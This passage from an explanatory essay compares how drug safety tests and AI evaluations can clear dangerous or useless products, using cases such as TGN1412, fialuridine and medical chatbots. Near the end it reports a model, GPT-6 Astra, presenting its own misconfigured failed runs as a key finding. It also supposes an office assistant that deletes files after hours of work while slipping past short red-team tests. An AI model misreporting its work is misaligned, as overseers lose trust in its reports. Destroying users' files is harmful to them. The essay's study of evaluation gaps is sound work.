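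The model assumes that there is a very large supply of possible candidates, that fewer than about 10% of them are good, and that the company can score them before human trials and set a pass mark. The figures above also assume bell curves. When Scannell and Bosley tried other distributions, the results were sometimes identical, often similar and occasionally different.

A better test helps much more when good candidates are rare. If half the candidates were good, a random pick would be right half the time, leaving less room for a better test to improve the result. That is why the authors apply their results more to discovery and preclinical testing than to human trials. AI developers are even further from the situation the authors describe, because they test only a few models at a time.

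Better tests also help less when the pass mark is lenient. In one of Mellnik and Scannell's examples, 39% of candidates pass regardless of the test's validity. Raising the validity from 0.1 to 0.2 increases a passing candidate's chance of a good return by 18%, but raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds only 1.5%. Because so many bad candidates pass, improving an already excellent test does little to increase the proportion of good ones among those that pass.

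Scannell and colleagues' best historical example is the search for antibiotics. In the early 1930s Gerhard Domagk tested dyes, probably no more than several hundred, on infected mice, which led to Prontosil, the first sulfa drug. By the late 1990s companies had switched to screening huge collections of compounds against single bacterial proteins. GlaxoSmithKline ran 67 such campaigns, with up to 500,000 compounds in each, and found no broad-spectrum drug worth taking into human trials. Many of the compounds that stuck to an isolated protein probably couldn't get into a living bacterium or were pumped back out. Domagk's tests in mice covered all of these problems at once. The dye that led him to Prontosil did nothing to bacteria in a dish, because the body has to convert it into its active form, so a dish test alone would have rejected it.

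In the model, the best of 200 compounds on a test with a validity of 0.8 is more likely to work than the best of 10 million on a test with a validity of 0.2. But those validities are illustrative, and nobody measured them for the real screens. The later companies also had a harder task, since they wanted drugs that kill many kinds of bacteria and their collections contained few suitable compounds. Scannell and colleagues reply that companies found plenty of broad-spectrum antibiotics between the 1940s and the 1960s using tests much like Domagk's. That is a fair reply, but the antibiotics that were easier to find may still have run out by the 1990s. Scannell also has a commercial interest, as the paper discloses, because he owns shares in a consultancy whose clients include firms that sell disease models.

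Several mediocre tests in a row don't easily make up for the lack of a good one. Scannell and Bosley compared the options for a pool in which one candidate in ten is good, with each test passing the top tenth. With a single test of validity 0.9, it takes 14 candidates to find one good one. With two tests of validity 0.7 it takes 33, and with three of validity 0.6 it takes 70, because each extra test rejects more good candidates. Even then, a larger share of the candidates that pass are bad than with the single test.

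### Why weak tests stay in use

Companies rarely find out how good their tests are, because they check each stage only against the next one, and only the last stage against the regulator's decision. A cell test looks good if the compounds it selects go on to work in mice, and a mouse test looks good if its compounds do well in early trials.

Suppose the cell test and the mouse test for the imaginary kidney pill both favour compounds that prevent new scarring, but most patients have old scars. The cell test will then predict the mouse results very well but will hardly predict how patients respond. It will look successful to the researchers who run it until the drug reaches Phase 2 several years later.

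Companies don't test rejected candidates in people, so they don't learn whether those candidates would have worked. In the worked example, the first two stages reject 700 of the 1,000 good candidates before any patient has taken them. Researchers can't calculate a test's predictive validity directly, because they would need to know how both low and high scorers did in people.

Large databases don't fill this gap. *A large-scale concordance study of toxicity findings across preclinical species and humans* (Liu and Fan, 2026) compared harmful effects in animals and people for 7,565 drugs. It included only drugs with at least one recorded effect in both. The data therefore exclude drugs that animal tests kept out of human trials and drugs that harmed people after showing no harmful effects in animals.

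Researchers may also have reasons not to examine their models closely. In *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, an interview with Lubroth, Scannell said that people who work on a disease rarely admit that their models are poor, because they fear losing funding for their projects. He added that a company that pays for a better cancer model may not keep the benefit, since rivals can copy its choice of target once it publishes early trial results. Scannell and colleagues cite a review of 28 investigator brochures (documents that brief doctors before a trial) for compounds entering Phase 1. Fewer than a third included an attempt to justify the animal model used to show that the drug works, and none compared that model with the alternatives.

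Scannell and Bosley also suggest that good disease models fall out of use because they succeed. A model that predicts well soon leads to an effective drug, which eventually becomes a cheap generic. There is then little reason to look for another drug, and researchers move on to diseases with worse models. Those models don't lead to cures, so researchers keep using them for lack of better ones. For example, laboratory models of stomach acid secretion led to two families of safe and effective acid-reducing drugs, after which companies had little need for the models. Cancer cell lines, which have a poor record of predicting results in patients, stayed in use for decades.

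If this is right, the average quality of the models in use fell even as laboratories became faster and cheaper. That would help explain why the number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending halved about every nine years between 1950 and 2010. Scannell told Lubroth that the figure has been roughly flat since then.

The evidence for this hypothesis is indirect. Scannell and colleagues point to an analysis of about 15,000 pairings of a drug mechanism with a disease, in which acid-reducing drugs called proton pump inhibitors had very high success rates and cancer drugs had very low ones. But once one proton pump inhibitor had worked in patients, the next was fairly likely to work regardless of how good the animal model was. There is also no record of how the average validity of disease models changed over those 60 years, because nobody could measure the validity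 of most models.

### When two safety tests miss the same dangers

The same arithmetic applies to tests for harm in both drugs and AI models. Suppose 100 of 1,000 compounds or models are dangerous, and a safety test catches 80% of the dangerous ones and wrongly rejects 10% of the safe ones. Then 20 dangerous ones and 810 safe ones pass, so 2.4% of those that pass are dangerous.

So 97.6% of the items that pass are safe, compared with 90% of all items before testing. Liu and Fan cite an earlier study of 182 drugs in which 86% of clean results in animals matched clean results in people, and conclude that a clean animal result strongly predicts safety. The 86% figure alone can't establish that, because it also depends on how many of the drugs were harmful. For their own analysis, Liu and Fan rely mainly on likelihood ratios, which come from the same kind of division as the stage formula and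 depend less on how common the harm is.

Adding a second test could improve on 2.4%. How much it helps depends on whether it gets the same cases wrong as the first.

| Second test | Dangerous items that pass both | Safe items that pass both | Share of passes that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 810 | 2.4% |
| Equally good, with independent errors | 4 | 729 | 0.5% |
| Equally good, with identical errors | 20 | 810 | 2.4% |
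| Same blind spots, but new false alarms | 20 | 729 | 2.7% |
| Catches only half the dangerous items, with independent errors | 10 | 729 | 1.4% |

The second test catches 80% of the dangerous items that the first one missed if the errors are independent, but none of them if the two tests have the same blind spots. In the latter case, the second test can even make things slightly worse, because it removes safe items and leaves all the dangerous ones. Scannell and Bosley found a similar effect in drug discovery. A second test that agrees closely with the first, but has little correlation with results in people, can lower the share of good candidates among those that pass. A compound that scores well on both tests is then more likely to have some irrelevant quality that raises its score on both.

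The last row of the table shows that a much weaker second test can be more useful than a copy of the first if it fails in different cases. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make the same argument about methods for making AI models safe rather than testing them. If a developer uses ten methods that each fail 10% of the time, and the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in 10 billion cases. If they always fail together, the risk is still 10%, as with a single method. Dung and Mai checked seven methods against seven conditions that could defeat them and tentatively concluded that the methods share many weaknesses but differ enough to make some combinations worthwhile. Their analysis is theoretical, so it doesn't provide a measured correlation for the formula.

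For AI tests, the blind spot could simply be the length of the test. Suppose a developer checks the imaginary office assistant with two large sets of hostile prompts, each a single message. If the assistant deletes files only after several hours of work, it will pass both sets, and a third set of single messages would also miss the problem. A long trial in a sandbox might catch it, even if the trial is cruder in other respects.

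*Animal to human translation* describes a survey that shows how much two kinds of drug test overlap. In it, 12 companies reported 221 toxic effects in people from 150 compounds. Tests on rodents had predicted 43% of these effects and tests on other animals 63%. Together they had predicted 71%. The combined figure would have been about 79% (1 − 0.57 × 0.37) if their misses were independent, and 63% if the rodent tests had detected nothing that the others missed. Adding the rodent tests therefore helped about half as much as adding an independent test would have. Like Liu and Fan's data, the survey leaves out compounds that never reached people.

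Sometimes every early test misses the same danger. In 1993, fifteen people with hepatitis B joined a trial of an antiviral drug called fialuridine. The results were promising for the first eight weeks, but by week 13 the researchers had stopped the trial because patients were developing liver failure. Of the seven people affected, five died and two needed emergency transplants. Xu, Nishimura and colleagues (2014) report in *Fialuridine Induces Acute Liver Failure in Chimeric TK-NOG Mice* that the company developing the drug had data from mice, rats, dogs and monkeys, and that a later review by the US National Academy of Sciences found no warning in any of it. Rats had taken a daily dose about 2,000 times the highest given to patients, relative to body weight, for a month without significant abnormalities.

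Tests in all four species missed the drug's toxicity, perhaps for the same reason. Some evidence suggests that a protein in human mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, carries the drug inside them, where it does its damage, and that mouse mitochondria lack this protein. If the other animals lack it too, testing a fifth ordinary species would probably have missed the toxicity as well. A short human trial could also have missed it, since the five participants who took the drug for less than four weeks showed no sign of toxicity.

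Xu and colleagues later gave fialuridine to mice whose livers consisted mostly of human cells. At a high dose, all the animals were lethargic by the third day, and several had jaundice. Signs of liver damage appeared even at ten times the human dose, while ordinary mice tolerated a dose 160 times as large as that for two weeks. Sofosbuvir, a related drug that doesn't harm patients' livers, didn't harm the mice with human liver cells either. Those mice revealed a danger that all four standard species had missed. But the team knew what it was looking for and tested only one harmful drug and one safe one, so we can't tell from this experiment how often such mice would reveal a new danger.

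## How can a safety test clear a dangerous drug?

A laboratory can follow its protocol exactly, get an accurate result, and still clear a drug that injures people, because the injury depends on something the test left out. Fialuridine's animal tests left out a feature of human mitochondria. Other tests have left out a type of cell, the microbes that animals encounter outside a laboratory, the other medicines a patient takes, or the outcome that doctors wanted to improve.

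### Missing cells: TGN1412

On 13 March 2006, eight healthy men in London took part in the first human trial of TGN1412, a drug later renamed theralizumab. It is an antibody, a protein that attaches to a specific target. TGN1412 attaches to CD28, a molecule on the surface of T cells, the white blood cells that direct many immune attacks. A T cell normally becomes active when it recognises foreign material and receives a signal through CD28. TGN1412 can activate T cells through CD28 even when they haven't recognised anything foreign.

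The German company TeGenero developed the antibody TGN1412 in the hope of treating autoimmune diseases such as rheumatoid arthritis. Tyrsin, Chuvpilo and colleagues (2016), most of whom worked for the company that later took over the drug, review the evidence that TeGenero had. In rodents, similar antibodies strongly increased regulatory T cells, which restrain the rest of the immune system, and treated model diseases without visible side effects. Macaque monkeys tolerated up to 50 milligrams of TGN1412 per kilogram of body weight. When human white blood cells were exposed to it in a dish, they did not release cytokines, the signalling proteins that drive inflammation.

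The company calculated the starting dose for people from the monkey result, as Sims describes in *Calculation of the Minimum Anticipated Biological Effect Level (MABEL)*, a presentation for an industry task force. Adjusted for body size, 50 milligrams per kilogram in a monkey corresponded to 16 in a person. The usual rule was to divide that by at least 10, which would have allowed a starting dose of up to 1.6. The company divided it by 160 and chose 0.1.

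Six of the men received the drug and two received salt water. The infusions began at 8 a.m., ten minutes apart, and each took three to six minutes. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006), written by hospital doctors who later treated the men, gives an hour-by-hour account. The severe headaches started 50 to 90 minutes after infusion, so at least five of the eight men had received their infusions before the first headache. Back pain, nausea, diarrhoea and high fever followed. Blood pressure fell after about four hours, and an hour later one man showed signs of respiratory failure. At 12 hours another man needed a ventilator. By 16 hours all six were in intensive care, and their lungs and kidneys were failing.

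Within an hour of infusion, the men's median blood level of TNF-alpha, an inflammatory cytokine, had risen from about 3 to 1,760 picograms per millilitre. Within eight hours, their count of lymphocytes (T cells and related white blood cells) had fallen by about 97%, whereas the drug had temporarily raised the count in animals. British regulators tested material from the same batch and found no contamination, manufacturing fault or dosing error.

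All six men survived, with the help of dialysis and high doses of steroids. The two sickest needed organ support for 8 and 16 days, and one of them had patches of dead tissue on his fingers and toes. All the patients had cognitive deficits over two years of follow-up, according to *Immune reconstitution and clinical recovery following anti-CD28 antibody (TGN1412)-induced cytokine storm* (Panoskaltsis, McCarthy and Stagg, 2020).

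Macaques had seemed a good test animal because TGN1412 binds to their CD28 as tightly as to the human version. *Signaling Signatures and Functional Properties of Anti-Human CD28 Superagonistic Antibodies* reports sequencing the molecule in 25 monkeys and finding its outer part identical to ours. But macaques carry CD28 on fewer kinds of cell. They lose it on effector memory T cells, which develop after past infections and can release cytokines quickly, so the drug had no target on those cells. People keep CD28 on them, and in the volunteers these cells flooded the blood with cytokines. Tyrsin and colleagues consider this difference the most important reason the monkey tests did not predict the volunteers' reaction.

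The blood-cell test did include human effector memory T cells, but T cells from blood are unusually insensitive to TGN1412. In lymph nodes and other tissues, T cells touch neighbouring cells, and this contact gives them a weak, constant signal that the drug amplifies. T cells in the bloodstream lose the contact and the signal. Blood is the easiest human tissue to collect, but, according to *Method for Preclinical Testing of Immunomodulatory Drugs*, a patent document, it contains less than 1% of a person's T cells at any moment.

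Römer, Berr and colleagues (2011) later reproduced the reaction in a dish by restoring contact between cells. In *Preculture of PBMCs at high cell density increases sensitivity of T-cell responses*, they briefly crowded blood cells together before adding TGN1412. These cells released massive amounts of cytokines, while cells first grown at low density did not. The effect depended on this contact, and most of the inflammatory cytokines came from effector memory T cells.

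In *"Cytokine storm" in the phase I trial of monoclonal antibody TGN1412*, Stebbings, Findlay and colleagues (2007) had already provoked the reaction another way, by fixing the antibody to a surface before exposing white blood cells to it. Tyrsin and colleagues object that this method shows what the antibody can do, but not how much of it must be dissolved in blood to have that effect.

The lack of CD28 in monkeys may not be the whole explanation. In *Cell contact-dependent priming and Fc interaction with CD32+ immune cells* (2014), T cells taken out of the crowded cultures responded only moderately until the researchers linked the antibodies together. *Living in LALA land*, a review of antibody design, argues that researchers have underestimated the role of the antibody's tail, which other immune cells can bind. If so, a test on purified T cells would also have underestimated the danger,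 even if every T cell had been in the right condition.

Laboratory rodents live in very clean housing, and *TGN1412 Induces Lymphopenia and Human Cytokine Release in a Humanized Mouse Model* notes that without exposure to infections they do not develop effector memory T cells. So rodents lacked the cells, monkeys had them without CD28, and those in the human blood sample were unresponsive. The three tests failed for different reasons, but all missed the same danger because none included working effector memory T cells with CD28. A company could reasonably have thought that the three clean results confirmed one another.

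This also made the 160-fold safety margin meaningless, because it was calculated from a dose that was harmless in monkeys, which could not have had the reaction at any dose. Sims calculates that the volunteers' dose of 0.1 milligrams per kilogram would have occupied about 90% of their CD28 molecules straight after the infusion. Occupying 10% would have taken about 0.001 milligrams per kilogram, a hundredth of that dose. Experiments published in 2003 had already shown that the mouse antibody TGN1412 was derived from made human T cells multiply at a concentration equivalent to about 0.003 milligrams per kilogram. Stebbings and colleagues concluded that the volunteers' dose was close to the one that stimulates the immune system most. Regulators later changed the rules for first human trials.

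Pound and Ritskes-Hoitinga argue that the case shows tests on even close relatives of humans can mislead. They also describe the "extrapolator's circle", in which researchers can know that an animal resembles people in the relevant way only if they already know how the process works in people, and then they may not need the animal. TGN1412 fits this only partly. Researchers found the difference in CD28 by comparing blood cells from the two species, which put nobody at risk. They could have done this before 2006, but they would have needed a reason to examine that one kind of T cell.

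The crowded-cell test has since had some success in predicting a trial's outcome. The drug's new owner used it to look for a dose that would activate regulatory T cells without setting off the effector memory cells. Tyrsin and colleagues report that the second trial in healthy volunteers started at 0.1% of the 2006 dose and rose to 7%, or about 7 micrograms per kilogram. No inflammatory cytokines appeared, and at the highest doses the volunteers briefly released IL-10, a cytokine typical of regulatory T cells. This is better evidence for the test than its ability to reproduce a known disaster, but nobody could ethically check its other prediction, that higher doses would be dangerous.

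### A missing environment: mice kept too clean

Laboratories keep mice clean because a stray infection can kill animals or change their immune systems, and because differences between colonies make experiments harder to repeat. *A facility for laboratory mice with a natural microbiome at Charité*, an account of a project at a Berlin hospital, explains that standard hygiene reduces this variation but leaves mice living in conditions quite unlike those of people. The practice improves internal validity but somewhat reduces external validity.

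*Laboratory mice born to wild mice have natural microbiota* (Rosshart, Herz and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to restore a laboratory mouse's natural microbes without changing its genes. The team transferred embryos of a standard laboratory strain into wild mice. The pups, called wildlings, picked up bacteria, fungi, viruses and disease-causing organisms from their wild mothers. The team then gave wildlings and ordinary laboratory mice two treatments that had looked promising in laboratory mice but failed in people.

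One was an antibody that activates CD28, as TGN1412 does. In ordinary mice it increased regulatory T cells and IL-10, according to BioCentury's *Mice with wild microbiomes predict clinical results* (2019). In the wildlings it raised inflammatory cytokines instead. Mpande's summary of the study for an immunology education site lists TNF and interferon-gamma among them, the first two to surge in the London volunteers. The other treatment blocked TNF during septic shock, a collapse brought on by severe infection. It saved ordinary mice but not wildlings, and it had not helped patients either.

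Because the two groups had the same genes, the experiment is good evidence that the animals' surroundings, not their species, caused the difference in response. It is much weaker evidence that wildlings predict human reactions in general. The team chose two cases in which laboratory mice were known to respond differently from people, so an animal that reacted badly to every immune treatment would also have matched the human result in both. A fairer trial would include treatments that worked in both laboratory mice and people, to see whether they also work in wildlings.

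Giving mice natural microbes need not make experiments less repeatable. NIH's *"Wildling" mice could help translate results in animal models* (2019) reports that the wildlings' microbes stayed stable for five generations. After a week of antibiotics, the wildlings' gut microbes recovered fully, while those of ordinary laboratory mice did not.

### Missing time: fialuridine

The hepatitis B patients were supposed to take fialuridine for 24 weeks, but earlier human trials had lasted no more than four. After the doctors stopped the drug in week 13, some patients kept getting worse for weeks.

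Cells build fialuridine into the DNA of their mitochondria, which then make faulty parts. The delay probably occurs because a liver cell can keep working for a while with the healthy parts it already has. By the time blood tests reveal a problem, damage has been building up for weeks. Hepatitis B itself also inflames the liver, so doctors had another plausible explanation for abnormal results.

An experiment on woodchucks, which get a similar form of hepatitis, shows that a month-long test could miss the drug's danger. Tennant and colleagues (1998) gave the animals fialuridine every day and saw no sign of poisoning after four weeks. The woodchucks began eating less after six or seven weeks, and within 16 weeks of the first dose every treated animal had died or been put down. Their livers failed in much the same way as the patients' had. The original tests had a different problem, since they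 used four other species, at least some of which seem to be resistant to the drug.

Companies had some reason to trust short studies. In the survey of 12 companies described in the previous section, 94% of the toxic effects found in both people and animals first appeared in animal studies lasting a month or less. But that percentage leaves out every effect the animals never showed, including any that would have taken longer to appear.

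### Missing medicines: terfenadine

Terfenadine, a popular allergy drug, went on sale in the United States in 1985. Unlike older antihistamines, it didn't make people drowsy. It also seemed harmless to the heart when taken alone at the normal dose.

Most people who took terfenadine had almost none in their blood. CYP3A4, an enzyme in the gut and liver, converts nearly all of a dose into fexofenadine, which relieves the allergy. A terfenadine trial in people with healthy livers who took no other medicines therefore mostly tested fexofenadine.

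Some common medicines block the enzyme, including the antifungal ketoconazole and the antibiotic erythromycin. In 1990 Monahan and colleagues described a 39-year-old woman who had been taking terfenadine with ketoconazole and developed torsades de pointes, a dangerous heart rhythm that can cause fainting and sudden death. Honig and colleagues (1993) then gave terfenadine to six healthy volunteers for a week and added ketoconazole. Unconverted terfenadine appeared in the blood of all six, and their hearts took longer to reset electrically after each beat, which can lead to torsades. The researchers had to stop the ketoconazole early in four of them.

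Woosley and colleagues (1993) found the reason in isolated heart cells. Terfenadine blocks a potassium current that the heart needs to reset, about as strongly as quinidine, a heart drug known to carry the same risk. Fexofenadine did not block it. The manufacturer withdrew terfenadine from the American market in 1998 and sold fexofenadine in its place.

No company could test a new drug with every other medicine. A pharmacy with 1,000 drugs has 499,500 possible pairs, not counting different doses, illnesses or combinations of three. But a company that knows how the body removes its drug can test a few well-chosen cases, such as taking the drug with a strong blocker of the enzyme responsible. This only works for dangers that arise through a known pathway, and only if someone asks what would happen if that pathway were blocked.

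### A missing outcome: the CAST trial

People who have had a heart attack often have extra heartbeats that start in the wrong part of the heart, and those who have many are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s doctors widely prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats, expecting the drugs to prevent deaths. The extra beats were a surrogate endpoint, a measure that researchers use in place of the outcome that matters.

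Surrogates save a lot of time. A portable recorder can count thousands of extra heartbeats in a day, so a small trial can quickly show whether a drug reduces them. To find out whether the drug prevents deaths, researchers must follow a large group of patients until some of them die.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) finally counted deaths. Before the main comparison, doctors gave each patient one or more of the drugs to check whether any suppressed the extra beats. Only patients for whom a drug worked by this surrogate measure could continue, and they were then randomly assigned to that drug or a placebo.

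Echt and colleagues published the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in 1991. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on a drug had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). Deaths from disturbed heart rhythm, which the treatment was supposed to prevent, numbered 43 on the drugs and 16 on placebo. The investigators then tested a third drug, moricizine. In the first two weeks, 17 of the 665 patients who took it died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of the 660 who did not take it.

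The extra beats did predict death, but probably because a damaged heart causes both, and removing the beats did not repair the damage. These drugs also slow the electrical signal through the heart muscle, which can start a fatal rhythm in a scarred heart with a poor blood supply. A surrogate is reliable for a drug only if it captures every important effect the drug has on the real outcome, and a count of extra beats could not capture the risk of starting a fatal rhythm.

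Doctors would probably not have noticed the problem in ordinary practice. Heart attack survivors sometimes die suddenly even when untreated, so a doctor who lost one patient in twelve over ten months could easily have blamed the disease. Comparison with a placebo group was needed to show that most of those deaths were avoidable.

### Good drugs that animals condemn

The biology of one species can also cause a false alarm. In 1984 the Swedish company Astra halted human trials of omeprazole, the first acid-reducing proton pump inhibitor, because rats on high doses for most of their lives had developed stomach tumours. Further studies traced the tumours to gastrin, a hormone that rises when the stomach stops making acid. In the rats, gastrin stayed very high for a long time and overstimulated a type of cell that is plentiful in their stomachs. Gastrin rose much less in patients on normal doses.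 Astra resumed the trials, and the drug went on sale in 1988.

In 1977 the FDA proposed banning the artificial sweetener saccharin after male rats fed very large amounts developed bladder tumours. Congress blocked the ban but required a warning label. Researchers later found that high doses cause a solid deposit to form in rat urine that irritates the bladder until its lining grows abnormally. Human urine has a different composition and doesn't form the deposit in the same way. The United States took saccharin off its list of suspected carcinogens in 2000.

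Both substances had unusually determined defenders, because Astra had already seen omeprazole work in people and millions of Americans wanted a sugar substitute. A company that got the same rat results for an untried compound would usually drop it.

### How much a clean animal result is worth

Animtests predict some kinds of human harm much better than others. In the survey of 12 companies, agreement was best for effects on the blood, the digestive system, and the heart and circulation, and worst for effects on the skin. For the liver, *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling* (Soheili, Gilzad Kohan and colleagues, 2026) cites agreement in only about 50–60% of cases. These differences are probably partly due to some effects being easier to detect in animals. A technician can count an animal's blood cells or see that it has vomited, but the animal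 can't report a headache or dizziness. Many human rashes are also allergic reactions that depend on the individual's immune system.

The survey's overall figure of 71% is the share of known human harms that animals had also shown, not the chance that a drug with clean animal results is safe. A laboratory that rejected 71% of all compounds at random would also catch about 71% of the harmful ones. Passing its test would be no evidence of safety, because the compounds it passed would be just as dangerous on average as those it rejected.

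To judge a clean result, researchers also need to know how often animals stay well when people do, and how common the harm is. In *Animal to human translation*, Leenaars and colleagues calculate these figures from Litchfield's older comparison of rats, dogs and people. The animals showed 76% of the effects that occurred in people and were clear of 72% of those that did not. An effect seen in the animals also occurred in people 68% of the time, and an effect absent in the animals was also absent in people 79% of the time.

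These figures imply that about 44% of the effects in the comparison occurred in people. A clean animal result therefore lowered the chance of a human effect from 44% to 21%. That is useful, but a result that leaves a one-in-five chance of harm doesn't establish safety. Drugs in development may also differ from those in Litchfield's comparison, in which case a clean result would be more or less reassuring.

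A test with a good average record can also miss one kind of toxicity completely. Macaques may reveal most kinds, but they stay well whether or not an antibody would cause a human reaction that needs CD28 on effector memory T cells. If TeGenero's researchers had put the chance of such a reaction at 10% before the monkey study, they should still have put it at 10% afterwards, however well macaques had predicted the toxicity of other drugs.

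### What each result covered

In all five cases, the early result was correct for the cells, animals or patients that the researchers tested. The mistake was applying it to a different situation.

| Treatment | What researchers correctly observed | What people inferred | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| TGN1412 | Macaques tolerated 50 mg/kg | People would tolerate 0.1 mg/kg | Effector memory T cells with CD28 |
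| CD28 antibodies in mice | Clean mice made more regulatory T cells | People would do the same | Normal exposure to microbes |
| Fialuridine | Rats stayed well for a month on huge doses | People could take small doses for months | Enough time, and a vulnerable species |
| Terfenadine | People who took it alone had normal heart rhythms | It was safe with other medicines | A drug that blocks its breakdown |
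| Encainide and flecainide | Extra heartbeats became rarer | Fewer patients would die | A count of deaths, with a placebo group |

Regulators use the term "context of use" for the specific decision that a test has proved reliable enough to support. Stating it in advance forces a company to be precise. "Safe in macaques" sounds like a reason to start a human trial. The more precise description, "safe in an animal whose effector memory T cells lack the drug's target", would have stopped one, but nobody at TeGenero could have written it without first checking those cells.

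## What do isolated capability tests of AI leave out?

The prompt in a capability test usually contains every fact the model needs. The test leaves out the people who will use the model, the tools and time they will give it, and the work that follows its answers. These omissions can make a model look more useful or less dangerous than it is. A chatbot that passes a medical exam may struggle to help someone who doesn't know which symptoms matter, and a model that fails a hacking test may succeed once somebody connects it to the right software.

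### Medical advice from chatbots

For a study led from the University of Oxford, three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. The doctors agreed on the best response to each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 UK adults medical scenarios and asked them to work out what was wrong and what to do. (LLMs are large language models, the kind behind chatbots.) The team randomly gave each person one of three chatbots or told them to use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search. Each person handled up to two scenarios, giving 600 responses per group. The team also gave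 the full scenarios directly to the models.

| How often a relevant condition came up | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a person | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| That person's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high for people without a chatbot as for chatbot users. Both groups chose the right response in roughly 43% of cases, while the models alone averaged 56% and guessing would have scored 20%.

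The table shows two separate losses. The first occurred because people didn't tell the chatbot enough. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the person began with only part of the necessary information, and the person added more symptoms later in only seven of those. The second loss came after the chatbot had mentioned a correct condition. It suggested about two conditions per conversation on average, and only 34% of its suggestions were right. Users were not much good at picking out the right ones, since only 39% of the conditions in their final answers were right.

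The chatbots were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues then checked whether cheaper tests would have predicted these results. They tested each model on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions and compared its scores with its users' results in each scenario. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%. The team also had a second model play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people did, and they did well in different scenarios. The simulated test included a conversation but missed most of what went wrong in real ones.

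The team collected its data between August and October 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current chatbots, which may be much better at asking for missing symptoms. Nobody in the study was ill, and a frightened patient might give a fuller or more confused description. But a higher exam score wouldn't show that a newer model helps people more, because exam scores didn't predict how well people did with the older models. In a statement from the Oxford Internet Institute, the team compared testing AI on real users to the clinical trials required for new medicines.

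### Medical devices that nobody tested on outcomes

A hospital buying an AI product will usually find evidence about its accuracy but very little about its effect on patients. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) examined every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. Over three-quarters were for radiology. Most of the devices reached the market through a route in which the maker must show "substantial equivalence" to an existing device, which usually doesn't require a new patient trial.

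The team found registered trials for 34 of the 1,357 devices. The main measure was diagnostic accuracy or another surrogate endpoint in 28 of those trials, and workflow in three. Only the remaining three mainly measured something that directly matters to patients, such as death, serious illness or the ability to carry out daily activities.

The true number may be higher, because the team found the trials by following links in the FDA's summaries and searched for publications automatically. Rokach (2026), in *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence*, searched the trial registry itself and counted a much larger total of 8,532 studies involving medical AI. But 38% of them check a model against existing records, and another 21% run it alongside normal care without influencing treatment, so most of these studies also measure the model and not its effect on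 patients.

Accuracy on scans is a surrogate, like the count of extra heartbeats in the CAST trial. A device that spots more tumours helps a patient only if the radiologist trusts it, the tumour would have caused harm, and treatment works. Even the first condition can fail. Bean and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists using AI read chest X-rays no better than radiologists without it, and both groups did worse than the AI alone.

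Abulibdeh and colleagues want the FDA to adopt staged requirements modelled on drug development. According to a summary by the medical information service epocrates, makers would test a device on representative past cases before clearance, study it in working clinics around the time of clearance, and run trials of patient outcomes afterwards. This would be more lenient than the rules for new drugs, which normally have to pass large trials before they go on sale.

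### Real work, and finished software

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) into a single index. It also gives models tasks from its own staff's work and grades the results by hand. In November 2026 it tested six recent models this way. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that lead the benchmark index.

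Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, describe an October round with slightly older models, in which work by the two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, satisfied an average of 65% of the items on a marking scheme. Even so, Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if an employee had submitted it. Many of the items satisfied may have been the easy ones.

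One of the October tasks was to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. GPT-6 Astra set the limit on their output so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An exam question about experimental design probably wouldn't reveal this weakness, because the examiner would already have set up the experiment properly.

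Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the October round had only 11 tasks, all from one small organisation. Epoch had also dropped a simple chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first attempt. Removing tasks that models can do makes the models look less capable. The results are still a useful check on ordinary benchmarks, including those meant to resemble paid work. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three benchmarks of this kind and expected models with higher scores to be more useful. But the tasks were so well defined and self-contained that even a very high score wouldn't mean a model could do the whole job.

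In software development, researchers can measure the gap between doing a task and finishing a product. For *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, then compared how the two developers' output changed. The table gives the estimated effect of adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised.

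| Output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

With AI, developers produced 17 times as many lines of code but 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release. In their model, extra code is a poor substitute for that work, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 (0 would mean no substitution). If code and human work carried equal weight at one stage, the standard formula implies that even an unlimited supply of code would raise that stage's output by only about 26%.

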